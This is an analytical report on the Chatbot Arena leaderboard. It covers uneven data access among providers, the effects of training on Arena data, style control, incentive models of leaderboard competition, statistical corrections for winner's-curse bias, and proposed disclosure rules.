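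Part of the inequality comes from how often Arena shows each model. In the researchers' daily samples, the most frequently shown OpenAI and Google models each peaked at 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's only model peaked at 3.3%. Comparing peaks exaggerates the difference, because each sample had only 100 to 200 battles and Google had far more models that could score unusually high on some day by chance. But chance can't explain most of a tenfold gap. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is sensible for a popular website, but it also gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

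Retiring models adds to the difference, because a provider gets no new prompts from a model that no longer appears in battles. By Singh and colleagues' count, 20% of proprietary models were still in regular battles in March and April 2025, compared with about 12% of open ones.

Private testing brings in even more data. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three, roughly in proportion to the number of variants. They don't specify the total, but it was probably all of Arena's battles. The rate was somewhat higher on 11 March 2025, when three Cohere variants made 41 appearances in the 150 battles the researchers sampled, but that day was unusually busy for all three. Adding variants can't increase the data indefinitely, because visitors start only so many battles a day. Each extra variant takes battles away from other models,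 including public ones whose scores would benefit from more votes.

### How far new prompts resemble old ones

Old prompts are useful for training only if future visitors ask similar things. Singh and colleagues checked this with 197,217 single-turn conversations from Cohere's logs. Removing duplicates shrank a month's prompts by 20.1% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

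The logs cover only prompts that reached Cohere's models, but the sample is probably fairly typical because visitors write their first prompt without knowing which models will answer. The March peak may be partly an artifact of double logging, since Cohere had several variants in testing that month and a battle between two of them would have put the same prompt in its logs twice. Double logging can't explain the overlap between December and January.

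In July 2025, according to its changelog, Arena strengthened a filter that limits how many votes count on each of the most frequently submitted prompts. The filter removes about 10% of all votes. A provider now gains less by preparing answers to the most popular prompts, although votes on less common repeated prompts still count.

Old data is probably useful mostly because it resembles new prompts in looser ways, such as subject, language and phrasing. These change over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A provider with a steady supply of recent prompts can adjust its training to such changes, which old public datasets don't reflect.

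Arena also changes the mix itself. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-to-one chats. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder than in its other battles, and more of them involve coding. Such a shift can change every model's true score and may erase some of what a provider gained by fitting the old mix.

### What training on Arena data achieved

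Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such data by training three versions of a model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They started from a base model that Cohere uses for its Command family and trained each version on the same number of examples, about 166,000. The share of examples that came from Arena battles was zero in one version, 30% in another and 70% in the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection for following instructions, mathematics, coding and work in several languages.

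They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, the set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran all three on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. Most of the increase came with the first 30% of Arena data. The researchers consider this a cautious estimate because they did not tune the training settings and believe some companies have five to ten times as much Arena data. They also note that a provider can benefit without training on the conversations directly, by using them to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in its other training data, or to generate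 similar examples.

Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an AI judge, with no human votes, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard. The number of prompts is the weaker part of this objection, because the measured difference between the first and last versions is 26 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.

The AI judge is a more serious problem. ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's human ones for existing models, but most of those models weren't trained this way. An AI judge can rank ordinary models much as people do and still overrate one that has learned to give the kind of answer the judge scores highly. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raising the win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% is a gain of about 200 points. Human voters might have given the model a much smaller gain.

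The gain may also have causes other than the voters' taste. Arena battles contain answers from some of the strongest models available. If the training examples included those answers, the small model could have improved by imitating them, which would help its users outside Arena too. Because prompts often recur on Arena, the training data may also have contained prompts very similar to some in ArenaHard.

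The MMLU results don't settle how much of the improvement carries over outside Arena. Singh and colleagues read them as evidence that the gains are specific to Arena, but MMLU mostly measures knowledge, and a model learns most of its knowledge before this stage of training. Learning to explain things more clearly or follow instructions more closely would hardly change a multiple-choice score. A better check would have been to show the three versions to different people with different tasks, such as lawyers or nurses asking about their own work.

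The experiment therefore provides good evidence that training on Arena data can make a model much better at a test built from Arena prompts. It provides weaker evidence that the training would also improve the model's results with Arena's voters, though that seems likely. It provides very little evidence about how much of the gain comes from matching voters' tastes.

### How style control works

The easiest part of taste to measure is the appearance of an answer. Style control adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry fit, one each for length, headers, bold type and lists:

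log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₄x₄

Here a and b are the models' strengths, as before. Each x is the difference between the two answers on one of the four measures, and each c is a coefficient, the same for all models, for how much voters reward that measure. The procedure estimates the coefficients and strengths together by maximum likelihood, but the published score uses only the strengths. The score therefore estimates how a model would do if its answers matched its opponents' on these four measures.

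The length term, x₁, is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length. If one answer has 600 tokens (words or parts of words) and the other has 400, x₁ is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the coefficient for length is 1, the longer answer gets an extra 0.2 in log-odds, or about 35 Arena points. Style control would then lower the score of a model that usually writes 600 tokens where its opponents write 400 by roughly that much compared with theirs.

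The fit can separate length from strength because answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose two models meet in a thousand battles, and the first model's answer is much longer in some and about the same length in others. If the first model wins more often when its answer is longer, the fit attributes the difference to length. If it wins equally often in both cases, the length coefficient stays near zero and the fit attributes its wins to the model's strength.

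LMSYS found that length mattered far more than the three kinds of formatting. When it controlled for style, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Some small models had apparently matched larger ones partly by writing long, well-formatted answers. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick later fell from second place to fifth after the same adjustment.

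Arena seems to have made style control the default for ordinary chat by August 2025. That month, it announced in its changelog that it had returned the search leaderboard, which ranks models that search the web, to the plain Bradley–Terry formula. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently there and wanted to study the difference.

In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct two other biases in the battles it inserts into ordinary chats. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The fit now includes a term for each bias. The side of the screen is much easier to correct for than length, because it is unrelated to how good an answer is.

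Length often does have such a connection. An answer may be longer because it contains more information, and a solution that includes the steps is longer than one that gives only the result. If voters prefer these answers for their content, the length coefficient will absorb some of that preference, and style control will take away points the model earned. The adjustment only counts tokens, so it treats a useful extra paragraph the same as padding.

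Adjusting scores for length and formatting doesn't remove the effects of other parts of style. A friendly tone, praise for the user's question or a confident manner can win votes without changing either, and those votes still raise the model's adjusted score. A provider that trains on votes doesn't need to know which of these features works, because training reinforces whatever voters reward. Once padding answers no longer raises the score, more of the remaining gain may come from tone.

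Finally, the coefficients describe an average voter. Someone who wants a quick answer may dislike the long answers most voters prefer, and the adjusted score doesn't show how the models would rank for that person.

### Is pleasing the voters real progress?

Singh and colleagues describe training towards Arena's voters as overfitting, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Most of what they describe isn't overfitting in the narrower statistical sense, because the gain holds up with new Arena voters. The underlying disagreement is about whether success with those voters should count as progress for everyone else.

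Arena argues that a real rise in score has to come from a better model, and that helping providers find their best model is good for the public. This argument has some merit, because the person who typed a question is often the best judge of whether the answer helped. If millions of people prefer clearer explanations and a warmer manner, a company that provides them has improved its product. A test that ignored such preferences would have its own bias toward models that are knowledgeable but unpleasant to use.

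Voters can judge clarity and tone on sight, but they often can't tell whether an answer is right without checking it. When Chiang and colleagues checked the votes, they found signs that some voters had overlooked factual errors. Training on such votes will teach a model to give answers that are convincing as well as correct. Where checking is hard, making answers more convincing may be easier than making them more accurate.

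Arena's visitors also differ from many of the people who rely on its rankings. Singh and colleagues note that the visitors are often software developers and that prompts can't exceed 12,000 characters, which rules out questions about long documents. In a released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier warnings that AI developers could train models to specialize in whatever skills the prompts overrepresent.

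How much this matters depends on how far apart the models are. Voters reliably prefer much stronger models to much weaker ones, so a 200-point gap almost certainly includes a large difference in quality. But in November 2026, the top 15 models were within 34 points of each other. In the example above, making answers 50% longer was worth about 35 points before style control. An equally large effect from tone, which style control wouldn't remove, could move a model from fifteenth place to first.

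Usage data supports the broad ranking but can't confirm the order at the top. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched Arena scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic. Developers evidently choose models that Arena's voters rate highly, although the ranking may have influenced some of those choices. But 150 points is more than four times the gap between first and fifteenth place.

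Arena itself has started to measure things other than preference. In November 2025 it introduced a leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts, and others for fields such as medicine and law. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether people download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. One of its scores measures how reliably a model runs commands on a computer, which attractive formatting doesn't improve. These measures also have weaknesses, since an AI judge decides which commands count as failures and providers can train towards the measures. But providers would find it harder to raise these scores without making their models more useful.

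### What the ranking rewards

Whether providers train for Arena's voters depends on how much a higher rank is worth to them and what it takes to reach one. Two groups of researchers modeled this choice in 2026.

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes a contest in which each developer has a model of fixed underlying quality and can pay for extra training that raises its score on one benchmark. Each developer's reward depends only on its rank. Extra training brings diminishing returns, and a better model never needs more of it than a weaker one to reach the same score.

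They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change as long as the others kept theirs. They prove that if one exists, the models rank in order of quality. If a weaker model were ahead, its developer must find it worthwhile to pay for the training that keeps it there. The better model's developer could overtake it for no more than that cost, and so would have a reason to do it. The only possible equilibrium is one in which no developer pays for extra training.

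The contest often has no equilibrium. Suppose two companies have nearly equal models, first place is worth 100 to each and second place nothing, and the weaker company can overtake the stronger one by spending 10 on extra training. If neither trains, the weaker company will spend the 10. The stronger one will then spend enough to retake the lead, and the two will outbid each other until the weaker company gives up and stops spending. The stronger one then no longer needs its own extra training, so it stops too, and the weaker company again has a reason to spend 10. The contest settles only if, at every rank, overtaking the next model costs at least as much as the higher place is worth.

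Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium, but their theorem is more conditional. It depends on the rewards and costs, and it covers only cases where developers choose a definite amount of training rather than randomizing. The condition for endless competition still seems easy to meet at the top of Arena, where neighboring models are only a few points apart and first place brings much publicity. The reassuring half of the result is less certain there, because the argument compares what the same rise in the rankings costs two developers. A company with far more Arena data may be able to train for Arena's voters more cheaply than a rival with a better model.

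Their remedy is tune-before-test, in which the organizer trains every model on the same benchmark data before measuring it. This uses up the easy gains, so further training by the developer achieves little. They tested it with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and treated size as a stand-in for quality. Without the organizer's training, one of the models overtook the next larger one after only 18 extra training steps. After the organizer had trained every model for 3,000 steps, overtaking the next larger model would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

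Chen and colleagues extrapolated the second number by extending curves fitted to about 3,000 observed steps more than a hundred times further, so it shows that overtaking becomes much harder, but not exactly how much harder. The models also came from one family, and their differences in size made their true order fairly clear. The theory leaves out noise in the scores, and Arena couldn't apply the method to its closed models.

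Raman and colleagues instead model developers who care about the share of battles they win, not their rank, and who divide their investment among skills such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. A small improvement then brings a small reward, with no sudden jump when one model passes another. An equilibrium exists if the returns on investment diminish fast enough. Whether competition on Arena can reach an equilibrium therefore depends partly on its audience. Developers have little reason to train for a two-point lead if customers treat it as a near-tie, but those points may be worth a lot if customers notice only who is first.

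In the model, the mix of prompts also steers development. Each skill has a weight in the overall win rate, and the higher the weight, the more a provider gains by improving that skill. On Arena, the weights depend largely on what visitors type. If a third of the prompts are about coding, a provider gains more from better code than from better legal advice, even if lawyers would pay more for the AI model.

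If all providers train their models to please the same voters, the models could become alike. Raman and colleagues looked for this in Arena's scores from March 2024 to September 2026, using eight categories of prompt. They took each developer's highest-rated model and subtracted its overall strength and the general difficulty of each category from its scores, which left the model's relative strengths and weaknesses. These were no more alike across developers than would be expected by chance. Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively good at creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak at coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's fell into a different group. But the differences shrank later in the period.

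Developers also improved most where they had been furthest behind. For every 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained an extra 4.8 points there on average. Luck could produce some of this pattern, because a category score that was too low by chance will tend to rise when the next model gets new votes. Raman and colleagues found that noise alone did not explain the result, but they don't claim that the leaderboard caused it. Developers may be studying their Arena results and working on their weak points, or they may be responding to customers' complaints or their own tests. Arena's scores also don't measure how much of the improvement would be useful elsewhere.

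The field became much more crowded over the same period, from July 2024 to September 2026. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. A gain of 10 points from a more pleasing tone therefore moves a model up more places than it did two years earlier. In Chen and colleagues' terms, overtaking a rival now takes less effort, which strengthens the incentive to train for the voters.

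## Statistical corrections for selected scores

Several statistical methods can correct a selected score for luck, but not for voters' taste. Some need information about variants that the public never sees.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves the winner's score part of the way back towards its family's average, keeping only the share of the lead that is real on average:

corrected score = family average + (winner's score − family average) × t² / (t² + s²)

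As before, t is the spread of the variants' true scores and s is the standard error of each measured score. In the earlier example of 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, the factor is 0.85, which reduces the winner's lead from 33 points to 28 and its score from 1,433 to 1,428. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of ts / √(t² + s²), or 5.8 points, so the 95% interval for the winner's score is 1,417 to 1,439.

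The formula doesn't include the number of variants. For a variant that scored 33 points above its family, it gives the same estimate of the true score whether or not another variant in the family scored higher. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) explains that this holds for Bayesian methods in general. The full set of scores already shows which option won, so the fact that it won adds no information.

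The number of variants matters when an operator estimates t from the variance of the family's scores. With 27 variants, the measured variance has a standard error of about 28%, so a correction that should be 5 points could easily come out as 4 or 7. With only three variants, the standard error is as large as the variance, and the operator would have to assume a typical spread from other families.

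Shrinkage can also go wrong when the true scores don't follow a bell curve. If one variant is 40 points better than 26 others, which are all equally good, its score has almost no selection bias. But the estimated t would be only about 8 points, so shrinkage would wrongly lower its score by about 16 points. Andrews and colleagues simulated choosing neighborhoods where poor children do well later in life. Shrinkage intervals that assumed a bell curve contained the true value anywhere from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the city.

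A provider could also exploit the formula by adding deliberately bad variants. For 27 identical copies, shrinkage correctly removes the whole 13-point lead. But if the provider added 27 variants that were each 100 points worse, the estimated spread would rise to about 50 points and shrinkage would remove only one point of the lead.

Without the siblings' scores, an operator could shrink a model's score towards the average of all public models, but this would achieve little because those models differ so much. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, shrinkage would remove only 0.4% of the model's lead over that average.

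### Intervals for a winner

Andrews and colleagues developed their methods for decisions such as which job-training program to expand. JOBSTART was a US trial at 13 sites. The program in San Jose raised participants' earnings over two years by more than $6,500, while the effects at the other sites were small and uncertain. The government then tried the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where it did not raise earnings. In simulations based on the trial, the estimate for the winning site was too high nearly 90% of the time, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

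The simplest correction widens the interval until it would cover the true scores of all N variants at once with 95% probability. If the errors are independent and normal, the usual multiplier of 1.96 becomes the number c for which

(2Φ(c) − 1)^N = 0.95

For 27 variants, c is 3.11, so the winner's interval widens from 1,433 ± 12 to 1,433 ± 20. This correction requires only the number of variants and is valid no matter how the provider chose among them. But the interval is still centered on the inflated score, and it is wide even when the winner is far ahead.

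A conditional interval uses the runner-up's score instead of the number of variants. It considers only the cases in which this variant won, so its score must have been above the runner-up's. If the winner scored x and the runner-up r, the chance of a winning score of at least x from a variant with true score μ is

(1 − Φ((x − μ) / s)) / (1 − Φ((r − μ) / s))

The 95% interval contains every μ for which this chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The corrected estimate is the μ for which this chance is 50%, and it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

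In the example, the runner-up would typically be about 7 points behind the winner. The table compares the corrections for that case and for a near-tie.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1,433 | 1,421 to 1,445 |
| Shrinkage | 1,428 | 1,417 to 1,439 |
| Allowance for 27 variants | 1,433 | 1,413 to 1,453 |
| Conditional, runner-up at 1,426 | 1,431 | 1,410 to 1,445 |
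| Conditional, runner-up at 1,432 | 1,406 | 1,285 to 1,441 |

The last interval is so wide because a narrow win gives little information about the winner's true score. A variant with a true score far below 1,432 would rarely win, and when it did, its margin would usually be very small. The data are therefore not enough to tell whether the true score is 50 or 100 points below 1,432.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) restates this problem using p-values. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as good as the one observed if there were no real effect. The conditional method accepts the winner's result only if its p-value is below 5% of the second-smallest p-value. Suppose a provider tests whether each variant beats a rival model, and its best two variants have p-values of 0.001 and 0.005. Either result would be convincing alone, but the winner fails the conditional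 test because 0.001 is 20% of 0.005.

To avoid such extreme intervals, Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in a hybrid method. It first calculates a very cautious interval for all N variants, at 99.5% instead of 95%. It then applies the conditional calculation, assuming the true score lies inside that interval. For the near-tie in the table, the hybrid interval could not extend below about 1,409.

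The hybrid method gives a weaker guarantee than the conditional one. Whichever variant wins, a conditional interval contains its true score in 95% of the cases where that variant wins. A hybrid interval does so 95% of the time on average over all possible winners. That should be enough for most leaderboard readers, who want scores to be reliable whoever comes first, and Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method as the default. The stronger guarantee can require much wider intervals. In their neighborhood data for 50 cities, ordinary intervals averaged 1.1 percentile points of adult income in width, hybrid intervals 3.6 and conditional intervals 21.5.

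These corrections don't always change the conclusion. San Jose's lead over the other sites was so large that the conditional and hybrid estimates differed from the original by at most $3. Luck in choosing the site therefore couldn't explain why the program failed elsewhere.

The conditional and hybrid methods assume that the provider picked the highest score, so they can mislead if it also considered cost or speed. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid method also requires normal errors whose sizes and correlations are known or can be estimated. Arena could meet this requirement because a Bradley–Terry fit with thousands of votes provides the estimates. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to every position in a ranking, including the bottom, where scores tend to be too low.

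*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that shortens conditional intervals by choosing the winner partly at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be chosen. With the paper's settings and the 27 variants in the example, a variant 7 points behind the leader would be chosen about a quarter as often as the leader. In simulated pairwise comparisons with close competitors, the method's intervals were about half as long as the standard conditional intervals. However, the method can't correct a choice that a provider has already made, and a company may not want to choose its flagship model partly at random.

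### Resampling the test

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's luck by rerunning the contest on random samples of the test's own tasks. For a test with N tasks, their method has five steps:

1. Draw m tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each one.
2. Rank the models by their scores on this sample.
3. Take the model that came first and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the sample.
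4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a smaller sample contains more luck than the full test.

The result is an estimate of how much luck adds to the top score, and the operator subtracts that estimate from the published score. The same procedure works for every other rank.

The sample has to be smaller than the full test because of near-ties. If two models are equally good, one will still lead slightly on the full test. With samples as large as the full test, the method would count part of that lead as real and underestimate the effect of luck. Smaller samples are noisier, so an accidental lead matters less. But if the samples are too small, the noise also hides real differences, and the method subtracts too much.

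Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which gives 268 tasks for a test of 500. They call this a rule of thumb because no known method finds the best size for every test. In their simulations, exponents from 0.4 to 0.9 were almost equally accurate when the models were close together. Smaller exponents worked better when all the models were tied, and larger ones when the models were far apart. But on a combined set of 318 tasks from LiveBench, the correction was 0.1 percentage points with an exponent of 0.9 and 2.6 points with 0.4. The leader was well ahead, so the smaller correction is probably more accurate.

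They prove that the correction removes the main part of the bias if the models fall into groups of exactly equal quality with clear gaps between them. Real models don't, so they also tested the method in practice. In their split-half experiment, the correction reduced the top model's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation based on a coding test, they compared it with other methods:

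| Correction | Average excess left in the top score | Typical error of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Resampling all N tasks | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Resampling N^0.9 tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeatedly splitting the test in half | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage probably did badly because it used the spread of all 173 systems, which is large, while the leaders were close together. Even the best methods left a typical error of more than 1.5 points. They remove the upward bias, but they can't show whether a particular winner was lucky.

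Xu and colleagues then applied the correction to the full versions of the same 14 benchmarks, none of which uses human votes. AI judges score the answers in AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, and the others are scored on results such as whether a program works or a customer-service task succeeds. The correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, to 3.86 on a LiveBench category with 50 tasks, and it exceeded one point on seven of the benchmarks.

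The coding test, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real software problems for AI systems to fix. In a snapshot from February 2026, two systems shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues also used the resampled rankings to group systems whose order the test could not determine, and the top group contained 13 systems. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the top group contained more than one model.

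Arena could resample battles and refit the scores in a similar way, but the proofs don't cover this because they assume that every model attempts every task. More seriously, resampling can correct only for competition among the models in the data. If a provider hides 26 of its 27 variants, none of the 26 can come first in a resampled ranking, so the method can't estimate how much the provider gained by choosing among all 27. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting can add bias that their correction doesn't remove.

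### Requiring a margin on fresh votes

Another standard remedy is to choose the winner with half of the data and measure it with the other half. This removes the selection bias but leaves less data for the choice. In the job-training simulations by Andrews and colleagues, choosing on half of the data reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by about a quarter. Arena can avoid this loss by collecting new votes after the provider has chosen.

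The platform could also use fresh votes to apply a rule based on Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin. After a provider chose a variant by any method, the platform would ignore the votes from testing and collect a fixed number of new ones. It would rank the entry above the current leader only if the new votes put it ahead by more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference. Otherwise the two would share a rank. A model no better than the leader would pass at most 2.5% of the time, even if the provider had privately tested 50 variants.

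The rule should also let real improvements pass. For a real lead to pass 80% of the time, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 for the margin and 0.84 to allow for sampling error that shrinks the measured lead. If each model is in n battles against other opponents, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 491/√n. A 5-point lead then requires (2.8 × 491 / 5)², or about 76,000 votes for each model. With the 37,000 votes given earlier, a real 5-point lead would pass only half the time.

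Direct battles between the two models are more efficient, because each vote bears on the difference itself. The standard error is then 347/√n.

| Source of the votes | To resolve 5 points | To resolve 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Battles against other models | 76,000 for each model | 19,000 for each model |
| Direct battles | 38,000 in total | 9,500 in total |
| Direct battles between versions of one model | about 20,000 in total | about 5,000 in total |

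*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 1.8 million Arena votes, battles between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Similar models differ in only a few details, so voters decide based on those. The last row of the table multiplies the predicted logarithm of the odds by 1.37, which reduces the number of votes the test needs by about half. If a quarter of battles ended in ties, all the numbers in the table would fall by about a quarter.

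A rule that resolves gaps of 10 points therefore looks practical for important releases, although even the 9,500 direct battles it would take are more than twice the total votes Arena's leader had in mid-November 2026. Resolving the average gap of 2.4 points between neighbors in the top 15 would take about 165,000 direct battles per pair, so most of those neighbors would have to share a rank.

The platform would need to guard against repeated attempts. If a provider publicly submitted 20 models no better than the leader, at least one would have about a 40% chance of passing. Unlike private tests, these submissions are visible, so the platform can adjust the margin for the number of attempts. Keeping the total chance at 5% over 20 attempts would raise the number of direct battles needed for a 10-point lead from 9,500 to about 16,000.

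Checking the result while votes are still arriving causes a similar problem. If the platform checked ten times and stopped as soon as the new model was far enough ahead, an equally good model would pass about 10% of the time instead of 2.5%. To prevent this, the platform can fix the number of votes in advance or use a test that stays valid however often it checks. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) develops such tests for fixed benchmarks and points out that most ranking methods don't protect against repeated checks.

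The rule would also delay recognition of small improvements. A provider whose models improve by 4 points per release would often fail at first. But if the platform compared each new entry with the last one that passed, the improvements would add up, and the third release would be 12 points ahead.

### Methods for choosing which models to compare

Some recent work on adaptive data in leaderboards addresses a different problem. Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so the ranking can depend on which pairs Arena chooses if the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit perfectly.

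*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for uneven sampling as Arena does, by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs. It also uses an AI judge to predict votes on prompts that no person has judged, and corrects the judge's biases using the human votes. With enough data, the result is at least as precise as one from human votes alone. Extra precision would be useful because the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29 in an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's math leaderboard. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) instead tries to reduce the number of comparisons by choosing the most informative pairs and prompts.

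Neither method removes the selection bias from private testing. Weighting works because the platform knows how likely it was to show each pair, but it can't make up for 26 variants whose votes are missing from the data. If the winner's testing votes count towards its score, both methods would make the estimate more precise but leave it too high. They could still reduce the number of fresh votes a margin rule needs.

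### Which corrections depend on disclosure

Most of the corrections for selected scores need something that selective disclosure hides.

| Correction | Information needed about the hidden variants |
|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Their average score and spread |
| Allowance for N variants | How many there were |
| Conditional interval | The runner-up's score |
| Hybrid interval | How many there were and the runner-up's score |
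| Resampling | The votes for every variant |
| Margin on fresh votes | None |

If a provider disclosed only the number of variants, readers could widen the interval but could not tell how far to lower the score. A list of every variant's score and vote count would be enough for every method except resampling.

Arena has this information for variants tested on its platform, so it could publish corrected scores without revealing the hidden ones. But readers would have to trust its calculations, and the corrections wouldn't account for any selection the provider did elsewhere. Scores based only on fresh votes wouldn't be biased by the provider's earlier choices, and outsiders could check them if Arena published the battles.

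## Rules for submission and disclosure

Most corrections for a selected score need information that only Arena and the provider have, so Arena's rules determine whether anyone else can apply them. Singh and colleagues sent Arena five proposals for changing those rules before publishing their audit in April 2025. Arena has since rewritten its policy several times and added safeguards of its own, but it has clearly adopted only one of the five proposals, a public list of retired models.

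### What the critics proposed

The first proposal would end selective disclosure. Arena would publish the score of every variant it tests, including private ones, and no provider could withdraw a score. Providers would also state how many variants they had tested before a launch, including earlier submissions. A company could still release the best of 27 variants, but readers would see the other 26 scores and could correct for luck.

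The second is a limit on private variants. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting the public try models in development and keeping companies anonymous until release, but they object to its scale. Each extra variant gives a provider another chance at a lucky score and more prompts and votes from unpaid contributors. The limit would be public and the same for every provider. It would apply to a whole company, not to each type or size of model, because Arena reaches many models through their providers' servers and can't check which model is answering.

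Singh and colleagues describe this limit in two ways. Their summary gives the example of three variants per provider at any one time, while their detailed recommendations call for a maximum per model launch. Only a limit per launch would reduce the selection bias. With a limit of three at a time, a provider could test three variants, replace them with three more, and continue. If each batch took a week, it could test 27 variants in nine weeks, and luck would contribute as much to the best score as if all 27 had been tested at once.

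A limit of three variants per launch would lower the bias for identical copies with 3,000 votes each from about 13 points to 5. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the part of the winner's score due to luck would fall from about 5 points to 2, but the real gain from choosing among variants would also fall, from 28 points to 12. The limit would therefore mostly reduce the provider's ability to find the model that voters like best. That helps competitors who can enter only one model. Whether it harms the public depends on how much of the lost 16 points reflects quality rather than voters' taste.

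Singh and colleagues also make two proposals about public models. They want Arena to retire proprietary, open-weight and open-source models at equal rates, for example by removing the bottom 30% of each group once the rankings have settled. They also want Arena to use the sampling method from its 2024 paper, which favors the pairs of models where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. Both changes would spread the data more evenly among providers.

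Retirement can also make the ranking less accurate, because the Bradley–Terry fit depends on battles that link all the models. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models of known strength. The fitted ranking matched the true one when every model could meet every other, but four of the seven ended up in the wrong order when each model could meet only some of the others. The simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it on Arena, where millions of votes link hundreds of models.

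Arena's retirement rule at the time was also hard to check. Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were two newer models in the same series "and/or" if more than three providers offered something better for the same price or less. Singh and colleagues point out that the rule didn't define a series, that prices vary between hosting services, and that "and/or" left it unclear whether one condition was enough. Their own rule is clearer, but if proprietary models are stronger on average, Arena would have to retire some that score higher than the open models it keeps, and readers would lose up-to-date comparisons for the retired models.

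The last proposal is for Arena to report which models it removes. Its public code listed 47 of 243 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had effectively stopped appearing in battles. They suggest regular reports, perhaps every quarter, on which models Arena tested and retired and how often each was paired with the others, so that outsiders could get this information without an audit.

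### Arena's objections

Arena replied that it had always published results only for publicly available models. This policy makes sense because people use a leaderboard to choose a model, and they can't choose one its provider never released. Outsiders also can't check an unreleased model's score, and listing 27 code names from one launch would clutter the ranking.

These reasons justify keeping private variants out of the ranking, but not keeping their scores secret. Arena could list the scores on a separate page, or publish only the number of variants and the average and spread of their scores. Its mid-2025 policy already allowed something similar, saying that it might release data on models that had never appeared on the public leaderboard, labeling them "anonymous". The 2026 versions of the policy no longer mention this.

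According to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, Arena's operators also denied that a provider is treated unfairly when another submits more tests, because each company decides for itself how to use human preferences. They said they had always tried to honor every request their capacity allowed.

That is a reasonable answer to the charge of favoritism but a weaker argument against the proposed limit, because a rule that is open to everyone can still favor companies that can afford to build dozens of variants. Battles are also a shared resource. Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only. Unreleased models could therefore take part in up to 80% of battles, and the policy does not limit how many of those one provider can use.

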